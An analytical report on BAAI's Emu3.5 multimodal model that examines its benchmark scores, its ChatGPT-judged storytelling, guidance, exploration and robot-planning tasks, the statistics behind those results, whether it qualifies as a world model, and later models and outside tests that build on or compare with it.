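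| Test | Emu3 | Emu3.5 | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English (%) | 59.5 | 17.6 | 82.7 |
| MMStar (%) | 43.6 | 30.3 | 63.2 |
| MathVista (%) | 44.9 | 30.6 | 71.6 |
| MMMU (%) | 31.4 | 29.2 | 51.9 |
| MME, perception (points) | 1,176 | 832 | 1,692 |
| MME, cognition (points) | 213 | 271 | 695 |

Luo and colleagues suggest that designing a model for generation may weaken its understanding of images. This is plausible for Emu3.5, because its tokens preserve less detail than Emu3's and BAAI devoted most of the fine-tuning to producing images. Unlike Emu3, it also has no separate version for answering questions.

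The very low MMBench score may also simply reflect the format of the model's answers. MMBench is a multiple-choice test, and a model can fail it by giving answers in a form that the scoring software can't parse. BAAI's code provides settings for six tasks, including making images, telling stories and planning a robot's actions, but none for answering questions about a picture, so Luo and colleagues may have had to use the model in a way that BAAI had not prepared it for.

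The results are therefore weak evidence of how well Emu3.5 could understand images with the right prompts, but they are reason enough not to assume that it kept Emu3's abilities or improved on them. BAAI argued more broadly that next-token prediction suits both making images and answering questions about them. The published results for Emu3.5 add support only for the claim about making images.

### Where Emu3.5 stands in late 2026

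*WeLM-Image*, published in November 2026, compares about twenty recent systems but leaves out Emu3.5. The table below lists BAAI's 2025 scores next to the best scores from that comparison. Because two teams ran the tests, only the larger differences are meaningful.

| Test | Emu3.5 (2025) | Best open model (2026) | Best closed model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.86 | 0.88 (SenseNova-U1) | 0.89 (GPT-Image-2) |
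| DPG-Bench | 88.3 | 88.8 (Qwen-Image) | 87.3 (Seedream 5.0 Pro) |
| CVTG-2K, word accuracy | 0.912 | 0.902 (SenseNova-U1) | 0.907 (Qwen-Image-3.0) |
| LongText-Bench | 0.952 | 0.967 (ERNIE-Image-Turbo) | 0.980 (Qwen-Image-3.0) |
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.62 (FireRed-Image-Edit-1.1) | 4.67 (GPT-Image-2) |
| GEdit-Bench, English | 7.59 | 8.47 (HunyuanImage 3.0) | 8.66 (GPT-Image-2) |

Emu3.5 has fallen furthest behind in editing. Its 2025 scores would put it in the bottom third of Tencent's ranking on both ImgEdit and GEdit-Bench. *SenseNova-U1.5*, from September 2026, includes Emu3.5 in its own comparison and ranks it below three newer open models on ImgEdit. One of the three, SenseNova-U1.5 itself, scored 4.59 and uses 8 billion parameters to generate images, about a quarter as many as Emu3.5.

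In English text rendering, by contrast, Emu3.5's CVTG-2K score would still be the highest in the table. Its OmniContext score of 8.82 is also higher than any Tencent measured, but that comparison is doubtful. Tencent's highest score was 8.35, for GPT-Image-2, well below the 8.80 that BAAI reported for the much older GPT-4o, so the two teams probably graded differently.

GenEval and DPG-Bench probably overstate how well Emu3.5 compares with newer systems. Qwen-Image, a 2025 rival, has a higher DPG-Bench score than any of those systems. But on the newer Qwen-Image-Bench, which also covers visual quality and creativity, it scored 46 and GPT-Image-2 scored 63. Emu3.5 and Qwen-Image were close on most image generation tests in 2025, so Emu3.5 would probably also be far behind GPT-Image-2 on Qwen-Image-Bench.

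An outside test from March 2026 gave a similar result. *AIBench* (2026) had models draw illustrations for academic papers, then checked the content by having another model answer questions about the drawings. Emu3.5 scored 42.2, almost the same as an updated Qwen-Image (42.8), while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 61.6. The papers' original illustrations scored 70.1.

Public leaderboards, where people vote on images, avoid some of the problems with automatic scoring. *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that a model from NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 family ranked first among open models and fourth overall on the Artificial Analysis text-to-image leaderboard in May 2026. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 took second place on the Arena leaderboard in August, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). BAAI's model page does not give Emu3.5's rank on either leaderboard.

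## World-modelling tasks scored by a model judge

BAAI's claim that Emu3.5 is a world model rests mostly on four tasks that require a sequence of pictures and text: telling an illustrated story, explaining a procedure, moving through a scene and planning a robot's work. BAAI had ChatGPT compare Emu3.5's answers with those of Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image). Emu3.5 won more of the comparisons on all four tasks, narrowly for stories and by more than two to one for robot planning.

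### The four tasks and their data

BAAI built a separate fine-tuning dataset for each task. The table gives the sample counts from *Emu3.5* and BAAI's intended uses.

| Task | Samples | Source | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual narrative | 430,000 | Videos of fiction, science, history and daily life | Teaching materials, interactive stories, creative work |
| Visual guidance | 960,000 | Instructional videos | Assistants for education, design and creative industries |
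| World exploration | 200,000 | Walking and driving footage | Exploring real or imagined places, and a basis for robots |
| Embodied manipulation | 973,000 | Robot recordings | A basis for general-purpose robots |

In a visual narrative, the model writes a story and illustrates each part, keeping the characters and style the same. BAAI's published examples include a robot that discovers friendship, a race between Isaac Newton and Sonic the Hedgehog, and an account of how World War II ended. The last one says that Alfred Jodl signed the German surrender in Reims on May 8, 1945, but he signed it on May 7, and it took effect the next day. An error like this would matter in teaching even if the pictures were consistent.

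Visual guidance covers cooking, crafts, household jobs and similar procedures, and BAAI kept only samples with two to ten steps. The question can refer to a photograph. When asked how to pour water from a particular bottle, Emu3.5 produced one step for unscrewing the cap and another for pouring, each with a picture of that bottle. BAAI hopes that learning procedures this way will help later systems act in the physical world.

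For world exploration, a user describes a place or uploads a picture of it, and Emu3.5 shows what a visitor would see while moving through it. In the interactive mode, the user gives an instruction such as "turn left" before each new view. In the free mode, the model picks its own route and adds a commentary. The footage comes from Sekai and OpenDV, two open collections that together cover walking and driving in real places and video games. BAAI estimated the camera's path in each clip and used Qwen models to help turn the clips into prompts and descriptions of each movement. It then made four versions of each sample, with or without a starting picture in each mode.

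The count of 200,000 exploration samples is hard to reconcile with the 17.5 billion training tokens they account for. That is 87,500 tokens per sample, more than twice what fits in the model's context. BAAI may have counted the samples before making four versions of each, which would give a more plausible 22,000 tokens per version. Otherwise, the model must have trained on each sample several times.

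Embodied manipulation, which means handling objects with a robot's arms and grippers, is the task closest to what people in robotics mean by a world model. Besides the Open X-Embodiment recordings, the data includes 40,000 samples from the similar AgiBot World collection and 13,000 that BAAI recorded itself with two-armed Aloha robots from the Chinese company Songling.

### Folding a shirt

BAAI starts from a written task L and a recording of a robot carrying it out, which consists of the camera frames o(1), o(2), …, o(T). It divides the recording into N subtasks:

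Subᵢ = (lᵢ, O(tᵢ₋₁ : tᵢ))

Here lᵢ is a written instruction for subtask i, and O(tᵢ₋₁ : tᵢ) is the segment of the recording from the start of the subtask to its end. The last frame of the segment, o(tᵢ), is the keyframe, which shows the scene once the robot has completed the subtask.

Suppose L is "fold the T-shirt" and the recording is 30 seconds long, with 900 frames. A simple division might look like this:

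| Subtask | Instruction lᵢ | Segment | Keyframe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fold the left sleeve inwards | Frames 1 to 240 | Frame 240: the left sleeve lies across the shirt |
| 2 | Fold the right sleeve inwards | Frames 240 to 480 | Frame 480: both sleeves lie across the shirt |
| 3 | Fold the bottom edge up to the collar | Frames 480 to 900 | Frame 900: the shirt is a small rectangle |

In training, the model receives L and the first frame, followed by each instruction and its keyframe in turn. BAAI leaves out the other 896 frames, including all those in which the cloth is moving, to capture the important changes without modelling every instant.

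Given a photograph of a new shirt, the model alternates between writing a subtask and drawing its result. If hᵢ stands for the task, the photograph and all the earlier steps, the probability of the next step is

p(lᵢ, o(tᵢ) | hᵢ) = p(lᵢ | hᵢ) × p(o(tᵢ) | hᵢ, lᵢ)

The factor p(lᵢ | hᵢ) amounts to planning what the robot should do next, and the factor p(o(tᵢ) | hᵢ, lᵢ) amounts to predicting what the scene will look like afterwards. Emu3.5 does both with the same next-token prediction it uses for everything else.

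For a task such as folding a sleeve, Emu3.5 outputs a sentence and a still picture, not motor commands. A separate controller would have to work out how to move each of the robot's joints and how firmly to grip, and keep correcting these values as the cloth moves. BAAI's code labels this task "vla", the usual abbreviation for a vision-language-action model, but according to the *Emu3.5* model page, the program saves its results as protobuf files, which a separate script turns into text and image files.

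The published version is also too slow to guide a robot as it works. BAAI's manipulation test included tasks with up to 13 steps. At the speeds BAAI measured without DiDA, generating 13 pictures of 720 by 720 pixels would take about 55 minutes in plain code and 13 minutes in FlagScale. A plan made in advance could still be useful, but the robot couldn't wait for a new one each time something went wrong, such as a cloth slipping.

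In BAAI's most interesting example, a shirt's collar pointed towards the far side of the table, whereas in the training recordings it had pointed towards the near side. The camera angle and background were also new. Emu3.5 still identified the sleeves, collar and corners, and its pictures followed the written steps. This suggests that it had learned something about the parts of a shirt and wasn't just reproducing a familiar sequence of images, but this is a single example selected by BAAI.

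Most of the example pictures did not show where the robot's arms were at the start, so Emu3.5 placed the arms itself. BAAI presents this as a strength, and drawing the arms in sensible positions does take some knowledge of robots. But a usable plan for a real robot has to start from where its arms already are.

### What ChatGPT preferred

BAAI gave ChatGPT both models' answers and had it choose the better one or declare a tie. The lead in the last column is the share of wins minus the share of losses.

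| Task | Emu3.5 wins (%) | Ties (%) | Emu3.5 loses (%) | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual narrative | 49.2 | 10.3 | 40.5 | 8.7 |
| Visual guidance | 51.5 | 9.5 | 39.0 | 12.5 |
| World exploration | 65.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 31.0 |
| Embodied manipulation | 67.1 | 2.4 | 30.5 | 36.6 |

The criteria given to ChatGPT differed by task. Guidance had seven, including whether the steps were complete, clear and in a logical order. Exploration had eight, including whether the route was plausible and the space stayed consistent. Manipulation had six: clarity of the subtask descriptions, match between text and pictures, task progress, image quality, background consistency, and consistency with physical laws. For narrative, BAAI mentions only visual and textual qualities and the match between the two.

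*Emu3.5* cites these results in its introduction as evidence of "clear superiority" over Nano Banana. Its section on stories calls the two models comparable, which better describes a lead of 8.7 points.

BAAI reports the number of cases only for manipulation, so it is uncertain whether the leads on the other tasks are larger than chance. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses in n independent cases, the 95% margin of error on the lead is about

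1.96 × √((w + l − (w − l)²) / n)

By this formula, BAAI would have needed about 450 stories for a lead of 8.7 points to be distinguishable from chance, and about 220 sets of instructions for a lead of 12.5. The story percentages are consistent with as few as 126 cases (62 wins, 13 ties and 51 losses). With that few, the margin of error would be 16 points and the result would be only weak evidence of a real difference. For exploration, about 40 cases would be enough because the lead is much larger. The exploration percentages are consistent with as few as 29 cases, but the real number was probably higher, because BAAI describes a varied set that covered familiar and unfamiliar scenes, both kinds of prompt and both modes.

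BAAI tracked training with the public benchmarks ISG-Bench, OpenING and MMIE, but did not publish the finished model's scores on them. Those scores would have allowed a comparison with many other models.

### The 331 robot cases

The manipulation test is the best documented of the four. It covers five kinds of robot and more than 50 tasks, each with 3 to 13 steps. BAAI gives the total as 331 cases and lists three kinds:

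- 10 photographs that BAAI took in various indoor settings.
- 109 cases sampled from the validation set.
- 192 cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had altered the scene, for example by moving the robot's arm or changing the lighting, the objects, the camera angle or the background.

The three parts add up to 311, but the total of 331 is probably right, because 222 wins, 8 ties and 101 losses out of 331 give the published percentages, while no whole number of wins out of 311 rounds to 67.1%. Probably either one of the three parts is a misprint or BAAI left out a group of 20 cases.

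The margin of error on the share of wins is

1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329 / 331) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 points either way, which puts the true share between 62% and 72%. Using 311 cases makes almost no difference.

This calculation treats the cases as independent, but many probably aren't. BAAI seems to have made the altered scenes from sampled ones, so several cases may show the same robot doing the same job against different backgrounds. In the worst case, ChatGPT's verdict would depend only on the task, and the test would contain about 50 independent results. The margin would then be 13 points. Emu3.5 would still be ahead, so chance is unlikely to explain this result.

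It is less clear how well the test measures performance in new situations. BAAI writes that Emu3.5 did significantly better both on familiar cases and on ones outside its training distribution, but doesn't give separate scores for the two. The validation cases come from the same collection of recordings as the training data. The altered scenes look different, but the robots and tasks are probably the same. Only the ten photographs come from outside the datasets, and ten are too few to support a conclusion on their own.

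Gemini altered the scenes used in much of the test. If this affected the comparison, it more likely favored Nano Banana than BAAI's model, because Nano Banana was continuing from pictures it had made itself.

### What the comparison leaves out

ChatGPT is a reasonable choice of judge in one respect, because its developer, OpenAI, made neither of the two models, so the tendency of some models to rate their own writing higher is not a concern. But BAAI does not state which version of ChatGPT it used, or whether it swapped the order of the two answers to check for order effects. It also did not have people judge a sample of the same cases. For narrative, where the two models were close, even a small bias in the judge could have decided which one won.

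As with the editing benchmarks, Emu3.5's training may have suited it to the judge. BAAI had rewarded it for stories that a vision-language model rated as consistent, and ChatGPT judged outputs by much the same criterion.

BAAI published only the overall preferences, which is a bigger problem for the claim about world modelling. Of the six criteria for manipulation, only progress on the task and consistency with physical laws have much to do with predicting what happens when a robot acts. The others concern writing, image quality and whether the background stays the same. Emu3.5 could have won most of its cases because its backgrounds were steadier, even if it was no better at physics. For the guidance task, at least, ChatGPT scored each criterion before choosing a winner, and publishing such scores for all the tasks would show where the lead came from.

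The choice of opponent also limits what the result means. Nano Banana is a general image generator that can write text along with its pictures. BAAI had trained Emu3.5 on nearly a million robot samples in exactly the format of the test, and Google presumably had not done the same for Nano Banana, so it would have been surprising if Emu3.5 had lost. A better test of Emu3.5's plans would compare it with a model built for robots, or with a language model that writes the steps and a separate image editor that draws them. The second comparison would show whether having one model do both helps.

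Most importantly, nobody compared the answers with real outcomes, and no robot carried out any of the plans. ChatGPT judged consistency with physical laws from pictures, so it could detect a cup floating in the air but not a grip too weak to hold the cup. *Emu3.5* nevertheless describes the model as "maintaining strict compliance with physical laws", which goes well beyond the evidence.

The 109 validation cases presumably came with recordings of what the robot did, including the real keyframes, so BAAI could have checked the model more directly. It could have given the model the recorded instruction for each subtask, had it draw the result, and compared that picture with the real frame. The two would not match in every detail, since a folded sleeve can lie in more than one way, but the position of each object would be easy to compare, and the score would not depend on subjective judgment.

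BAAI acknowledges part of the problem in its discussion of future work, where it calls the model's new abilities, such as visual narrative and visual guidance, "still under-evaluated". It wants to develop Emu3.5 into a basis for robots that act in the physical world, and it plans systematic benchmarks that include human evaluation. Those benchmarks are a fair answer to most objections about the judge, but less so for manipulation and exploration, where the missing evidence is a comparison with real outcomes. Replacing ChatGPT with human judges would not provide that comparison.

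### Do consistent keyframes make a world model?

Whether a system counts as a world model depends on the definition, and in 2026 there were several. Chang notes that people originally associated the term with physics simulation and robotics, and that companies have since applied it much more widely. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found the label applied to video generators that do not explicitly represent actions. Under this loose usage, a world model is any system that generates a believable, coherent sequence of events.

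A stricter definition comes from robotics. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), another survey, reserves the term for models that capture how a robot and its surroundings change under the robot's actions. Their outputs must also help with something the robot needs, such as control, planning or the evaluation of a policy. The survey states directly that generating plausible future images or videos is not enough. *DriftWorld* (2026), which presents a model of this kind, expresses the task as

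o(t+1 : t+T) ~ W( · | o(t−F : t), a(t : t+T−1))

The model W predicts the next T frames from the recent frames and a proposed sequence of robot actions, a. A planner can therefore try several sequences on the same scene, compare the predicted results and choose the best sequence.

Some systems fall between these definitions because they respond to a user but do not control a robot. Matrix-Game 3.5, from the Skywork team at the Chinese company Kunlun, is one example. According to 智东西's *Matrix-Game 3.5WAIC首发* (2026), it generates an interactive world at about 20 frames a second on a single chip.

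The five-level scale from Zhu Jun's team covers the same range, and 机器之心 illustrates it with a glass pushed to the edge of a table. A model at the first level can generate a video of the glass falling and breaking. At the second, it can continue correctly when the user changes the viewpoint or the direction of the push. At the third, it has to judge whether the glass will fall and whether a hand can reach it in time, then output a grasp that a robot can carry out. Systems at the fourth and fifth levels explore on their own initiative or organize the work of several agents.

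Emu3.5 clearly reaches the first level in BAAI's examples. Its interactive exploration mode is an attempt at the second, since the user chooses each movement and the model has to draw the new view. The model does not reach the third level because it cannot output a grasp.

The best argument for a more generous verdict is that a verbal instruction can count as an action. If the instruction lᵢ replaces a in the formula from *DriftWorld*, Emu3.5's prediction p(o(tᵢ) | hᵢ, lᵢ) has much the same form. People often plan at this level, deciding to fold the left sleeve first without thinking about the angles of their elbows. A model that skips the details of movement could also look further ahead with the same amount of computation. The strict definition doesn't require actions to be motor commands, as long as the predictions are accurate enough to help the robot.

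The main weakness of this argument is how BAAI defined a keyframe. A keyframe shows a completed subtask, so every keyframe in the training data shows a success. Suppose a robot with a wet gripper is about to lift a heavy glass. A useful world model should predict that the glass may slip, so that the planner can choose a different grip. Emu3.5 learned from sequences in which "lift the glass" leads to a picture of a lifted glass, so it will probably draw one whether or not the grip would hold. BAAI also trained the model to continue from the middle of a task, partly so that it could recover from problems, but this teaches it what to do next, not which actions will fail.

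A model could do well in ChatGPT's comparison despite this weakness, or even because of it, since progress on the task was one of the criteria. A sequence in which every step succeeds shows more progress than one that correctly predicts a dropped glass.

Exploration comes closer to the strict definition of world modelling than manipulation does. The user supplies the action, which moves a camera instead of a robot's arm, and the model supplies only the result. BAAI also knows how the camera moved in the original clips. However, it measured only whether ChatGPT rated the scenes as coherent. A model could turn the view by 60 degrees when the user asked for 30 and still produce a coherent street scene.

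Emu3.5 is a world model in the loose sense. It predicts how scenes change over several steps, sometimes in response to instructions, and its predictions are impressively consistent in BAAI's examples. *World Models* proposes the name "generative world simulator" for systems that produce realistic scenes without necessarily allowing control, which describes Emu3.5 better than the survey's other category, "predictive world model". It is still unknown whether Emu3.5 meets the strict definition, because BAAI has not shown that its predictions are accurate or that they help a robot do anything. It is also unknown whether Emu3.5 meets the standard that Wang Zhongyuan described to 董 in June 2026, which requires correct physics and effects that can be traced back to actions.

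Some fairly simple tests would help. For manipulation, BAAI could show the model scenes from recordings in which the robot failed, give it the robot's instruction, and count how often it predicts the failure. For exploration, BAAI could have the model turn a full circle in small steps, then compare the last view with the first. It could also run its camera-tracking software on the generated views to measure how far each turn differs from the one requested. Emu3.5's weights are public, so other groups could run these tests too.

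## What other groups have tested and built

BAAI released three sets of Emu3.5 weights and the code to run them, and later added two demonstration programs along with the vLLM support and the apps. Anyone with suitable hardware (BAAI recommends at least two GPUs) can therefore test the model or build on it, and several groups have done so.

The release is incomplete. The *Emu3.5* model page lists an "advanced image decoder" on the same release schedule as DiDA, so other groups have probably tested Emu3.5 with its plain decoder and its slow method of generating images.

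### Articles, guides and stories

BAAI claims on the same page that Emu3.5 outperforms Nano Banana on interleaved generation (producing answers that mix text and pictures). Researchers at Alibaba got the opposite result in *Wan-Weaver* (Xing, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026). They assembled 512 requests on everyday subjects such as cooking, travel, news and product marketing, and half of the requests included a picture. A GPT model graded the answers out of ten.

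| | Emu3.5 | Nano Banana | Wan-Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the request | 7.65 | 8.53 | 8.71 |
| Narrative coordination | 7.55 | 8.19 | 8.33 |
| Content consistency | 7.56 | 8.53 | 8.50 |
| Image consistency | 7.50 | 8.38 | 8.13 |
| Completeness | 7.41 | 8.29 | 8.46 |
| Overall | 7.53 | 8.38 | 8.43 |
| Correct number of images | 48% | 66% | 93% |

Emu3.5 scored about twice as high as Anole (3.74), the next open model, but trailed Nano Banana on every measure. Wan-Weaver is the team's own model, so its narrow first place deserves some caution. But the team had no obvious reason to favor Nano Banana over Emu3.5, and a gap of 0.85 points over 512 requests is too large to be chance. Nano Banana does sometimes repeat nearly the same picture, and Xing and colleagues suspect this inflates its consistency scores.

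The image counts seem to cover only part of the test. The percentages for all five models the team tested are consistent with a set of 122 requests, presumably those that asked for a specific number. If so, Emu3.5 got 59 right and Nano Banana got 81.

A second test, *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, October 2026), found the same weakness. It used 600 real examples from travel guides, encyclopedias, recipes and children's cartoons. Each model wrote a complete illustrated answer and, in a separate task, drew the next picture in a real document. Language models judged the text and the match to the context, and specialized image models judged the rest. The table compares Emu3.5 with one version of SenseNova-U1, an open model that the team also tested without further training, and with Google's newer Nano Banana 2. Scores are out of 100.

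| | Emu3.5 | SenseNova-U1 (A3B) | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness of text | 14.0 | 24.7 | 90.8 |
| Logic of text | 75.2 | 69.2 | 97.5 |
| Beauty of images | 81.2 | 80.7 | 82.3 |
| Variety between successive images | 75.5 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| Correct number of images | 39.7 | 72.5 | 95.3 |
| Next image fits the context | 65.6 | 86.8 | 76.7 |
| Next image resembles the real one | 61.5 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
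| Mean | 59.0 | 69.4 | 84.8 |

Emu3.5 had the lowest mean score of the models, but the best logic score among the open models. Almost half of its gap to SenseNova-U1 comes from the number of images it produced. BAAI split its training videos into however many scenes or steps they contained, so Emu3.5 may rarely have seen a request for a particular number of images. If so, some fine-tuning might fix the problem.

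The automatic verdicts seem fairly reliable, since they agreed with human experts in 83% of 750 comparisons and a different judge model ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Yu and colleagues suggest that open models write poorer text because they are too small. Emu3.5 fits this explanation poorly, since it uses more parameters per token than any other open model in the test but scored lowest for richness. BAAI's fine-tuning on short captions and instructions may matter more than size.

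Emu3.5 also did worse in two smaller comparisons, both by developers of competing models. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) reports a 150-sample test in which its model did better than Emu3.5 at telling stories and predicting how a scene would continue, and about equally well at explanations. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (2026) introduces the model ILLUME-X and finds that Emu3.5 often does poorly when the link between text and image is abstract.

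These results are consistent with BAAI's if Emu3.5's advantage is limited to the formats it was trained on. BAAI found that Emu3.5 led Nano Banana by the most on robot plans, which the outside tests do not cover, and by only a little on stories, which they do cover. The broader claim about interleaved generation now looks wrong.

Wan-Weaver also challenges BAAI's reasons for training on so much interleaved video. Its planner, based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, writes the text and a detailed description of each picture, and its diffusion model draws the pictures. The planner was trained on documents with descriptions in place of images, and the diffusion model on single images and groups of related ones. Some of those groups were video frames, so video still contributed. Neither part was trained on real interleaved documents, but together they did better than a model trained on trillions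 of tokens of them.

### Knowledge and physical consistency

Luo and colleagues also tested image generators on WISE, whose prompts require knowledge of culture, time, space or science. Emu3.5 scored 0.633 out of 1 and Emu3 scored 0.337. This is one of the clearest gains between the two generations that anyone outside BAAI has measured, though some of the knowledge may have come from Qwen3. The paper's text ranks Emu3.5 first, but its table lists a higher score, 0.656, for another model, MMaDA.

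Emu3.5 also scored highest of five models at making several edits in a row, with 4.89 against 4.45 for the runner-up, Bagel. Keeping track of earlier changes is useful for illustrated instructions too. But on Unified-Bench, in which a model describes an image and then redraws it from its own description, Emu3.5 scored 0.51 and Bagel 0.83. Since Emu3.5 draws well from other people's descriptions, its own descriptions were probably the weak point. This fits its low scores for answering questions about images.

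None of these tests measures physics directly. The most relevant evidence is the part of *IntReal* in which a model draws the next picture in a real document, because the result can be compared with the actual picture. BAAI could have run a similar check on its robot recordings. Emu3.5's pictures were slightly less similar to the real ones than SenseNova-U1's, and they matched the preceding steps much less often. The similarity score covers only recipes and stories and mainly reflects whether the same ingredients or characters appear, so it would miss many physical errors. Still, a model that was unusually good at predicting how scenes change should have done better on this test.

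*Envision* (2025) tests causal processes more directly by having models generate a series of pictures of an unfolding event. Five models that handle both text and images produced more coherent causal stories than ten specialized image generators, but they still had trouble keeping objects consistent in space and time. The result supports BAAI's general approach of training one model on both text and images, but it provides little evidence about Emu3.5 in particular.

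### Drawing from coarse to fine

NextFlow, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, follows most of Emu3.5's approach but generates images differently. ByteDance built the 7-billion-parameter model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and trained it on 6 trillion tokens of text and images. In *NextFlow*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for the change. First, predicting an image row by row takes too long at high resolution, because doubling the width and height quadruples the number of tokens. Second, tokens designed mainly to reconstruct pixels carry too little meaning for a model that also has to understand images.

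NextFlow still writes text one token at a time, but it draws an image at 18 successive sizes. It begins with a single token for the whole picture, then predicts a 2 by 2 grid, then larger grids up to 64 by 64. Each step predicts its entire grid at once and adds detail to the earlier grids. ByteDance's formula for the amount of computation implies about 10,200 tokens per image, compared with 4,096 for Emu3.5. NextFlow is still faster, at 5 seconds for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, because it needs only 18 steps. Emu3.5 takes 10 seconds with DiDA, which is not much slower considering that it is almost five times as large.

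Coarse-to-fine drawing created a new problem. The small grids determine the layout of the picture, but the large ones contain nearly all the tokens, so training mostly rewarded fine detail. When ByteDance moved from images of 256 pixels to 512, NextFlow's GenEval score fell from 0.67 to 0.57. The team responded by giving each token in a grid of height h and width w the weight

k = 1 / (h × w)^0.9

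With this formula, the final grid of 4,096 tokens counts about 2.3 times as much as the first token (4,096^0.1), whereas with equal weights it would count 4,096 times as much. The loss then fell at every size, and the new visual flaws disappeared.

The published scores do not clearly favor either model. The figures below are for NextFlow after reinforcement learning.

| Test | Emu3.5 | NextFlow | Source of Emu3.5's score |
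|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.86 | 0.84 | BAAI |
| ImgEdit | 4.41 | 4.49 | BAAI |
| GEdit-Bench | 7.59 | 7.87 | BAAI |
| EditCanvas | 8.37 | 8.04 | ByteDance |

EditCanvas is the most informative of these, because ByteDance designed it and ran the Emu3.5 tests itself. ByteDance had a strong incentive to want its own model to win, and EditCanvas has 5,221 samples, far more than the other editing tests. Emu3.5 came second to GPT-Image-1 (8.67) and beat Nano Banana (7.76), which is the best outside support for BAAI's claims about editing. However, Nano Banana did slightly better than Emu3.5 at placing a given person or object in a new scene (9.17 against 9.04), a task on which BAAI had reported a clear lead for Emu3.5.

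ByteDance also ran small experiments on choices that BAAI made without publishing a comparison. Two of these experiments support Emu3.5's design. A single output layer for text and visual tokens reached a lower loss than two separate layers, and using plain text for a quarter of the training data did not make the images worse.

In a third experiment, ByteDance compared a tokenizer trained only to reconstruct images with one that also has a codebook for meaning. The first reproduced pixels slightly more accurately, but a model using the second learned faster and scored higher on GenEval. BAAI made a smaller change of this kind when it used SigLIP to help train Emu3.5's tokenizer, and a larger one might have helped more.

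### What controlled training runs suggest

In *Beyond Language Modeling*, researchers at Meta and New York University trained a series of models from scratch, changing one factor at a time. Unlike Emu3.5, these models did not start from an existing language model, which makes the results easier to interpret. However, the results apply only partly to Emu3.5, because the models are small, with 2.3 billion parameters by default, and generate images with a form of diffusion instead of predicting tokens.

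The study's findings on data mostly support BAAI. A model trained on equal amounts of text and video, 520 billion tokens of each, predicted text as well as one trained on the text alone. Models still needed captioned images to learn to generate images and answer questions, and Emu3.5's training included many of them. Models also learned to predict a camera's view after a movement described in words, and this ability came mainly from general training, including ordinary video, and much less from specialized navigation data. This is probably the strongest independent evidence for BAAI's central idea that a model can learn to predict the world from internet videos, although it concerns navigation and a different kind of model.

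The scaling results require some explanation. With a fixed amount of computation, researchers can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. If they find the best combination at several levels of computation C, they can describe the best number of parameters N and of training tokens D as

N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^(1 − a)

A smaller a means that extra computation should go mostly into data. The study found that vision needs much more data than language, so a is smaller for vision. A model like Emu3.5, which uses all its parameters for every token, must be the same size for both. If it is large enough for language, it uses more computation on each visual token than it should.

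Emu3.5's high ratio of training data to parameters leans in the right direction for vision. It trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times the ratio that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommended for text. But the multimodal study points to a better solution, a mixture of experts. Such a model contains many feed-forward networks but uses only a few for each token, so it can have the large capacity that language needs without using all of it for every image patch. Even a simple version, with one feed-forward network for text and another for images, improved text prediction, image generation and question answering. Emu3.5 uses the same feed-forward networks for both text and images.

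The study also found that content-based image features from SigLIP 2 worked better than features designed for reconstructing pixels, both for answering questions and for generating images. It compared only continuous features and raw pixels, so it didn't test discrete tokens like Emu3.5's. The result agrees with ByteDance's finding, which did involve discrete tokens, that meaning matters more than exact reconstruction.

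### Xiaomi's robot model

The most ambitious use of Emu3.5 so far is *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. The team started from Emu3.5's published weights and trained them further to generate what a robot's cameras would see. They also state that Emu3.5 is based on Qwen3-32B, which confirms what its dimensions suggest. The names of the project's leader, Xinghang Li, and a core contributor, Yueze Wang, also appear in Emu3.5's author list, so the team was well placed to know this, but the work is not fully independent of BAAI.

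The additional training used about 106 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Emu3.5 had already seen. It included ordinary image generation and editing, to preserve the old skills, and four kinds of robot data:

- **Scene generation:** the model draws the starting view from several cameras on the same robot, based on a written description.
- **Transfer:** the model receives maps of how far away everything is and a new description, and repaints the scene with the same geometry.
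- **Subtasks:** the model plans in written steps and pictures, as in Emu3.5's manipulation task, but with several camera views.
- **Video:** the model predicts 15 to 25 frames, at up to five frames per second.

The video task brings the model closer to the stricter definition of a world model. For recordings that include the robot's movements, Xiaomi turned the planned movements into images of the robot's outline and added them to the input. The model can therefore predict the result of a particular movement, which Emu3.5 cannot do. At five frames per second, its video frames are also much closer together than Emu3.5's keyframes.

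On WorldArena, a test of generated robot videos, Xiaomi's model narrowly ranked first among more than 100 entries, with 73.64 points to 73.06. It did best at following instructions and at showing plausible contact between objects. But of the five models whose detailed scores Xiaomi published, it scored lowest on the accuracy of movement paths (41.9, against 51.4 for the best) and on depth. Robots need accurate paths to plan with such videos, so the overall rank somewhat overstates the model's usefulness for planning.

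Xiaomi also tested whether the model can help real robots. The team recorded about 40 hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks: storing earphones, folding a towel and packing a box. The model then changed the backgrounds, textures and lighting in the recordings to produce another 40 hours per task. Xiaomi trained one set of robot controllers on the original recordings and another on the original and altered recordings together. Both sets started from π0.5, a model that turns camera images into movements, built by the American company Physical Intelligence.

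In familiar surroundings, the two sets of controllers did about equally well. With unfamiliar tablecloths and difficult lighting, including disco lights, the average rose from 36.9% to 63.2%. Li and colleagues call this a success rate in their summary, but the only measure they describe is progress, which gives partial credit, so a robot that completes the first four of eight stages scores 50%. The figures are almost certainly average progress, because each set had 27 trials in these conditions and no whole number of successes out of 27 gives either percentage.

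The gain is probably too large to be due to chance, though 27 trials leave its exact size uncertain. The experiment shows that Emu3.5's image editing is useful in robotics. It doesn't show that the model can predict physical events, because the repainted recordings kept the original movements. Xiaomi also didn't test a simpler way of varying the colors and lighting, which might have achieved part of the gain.

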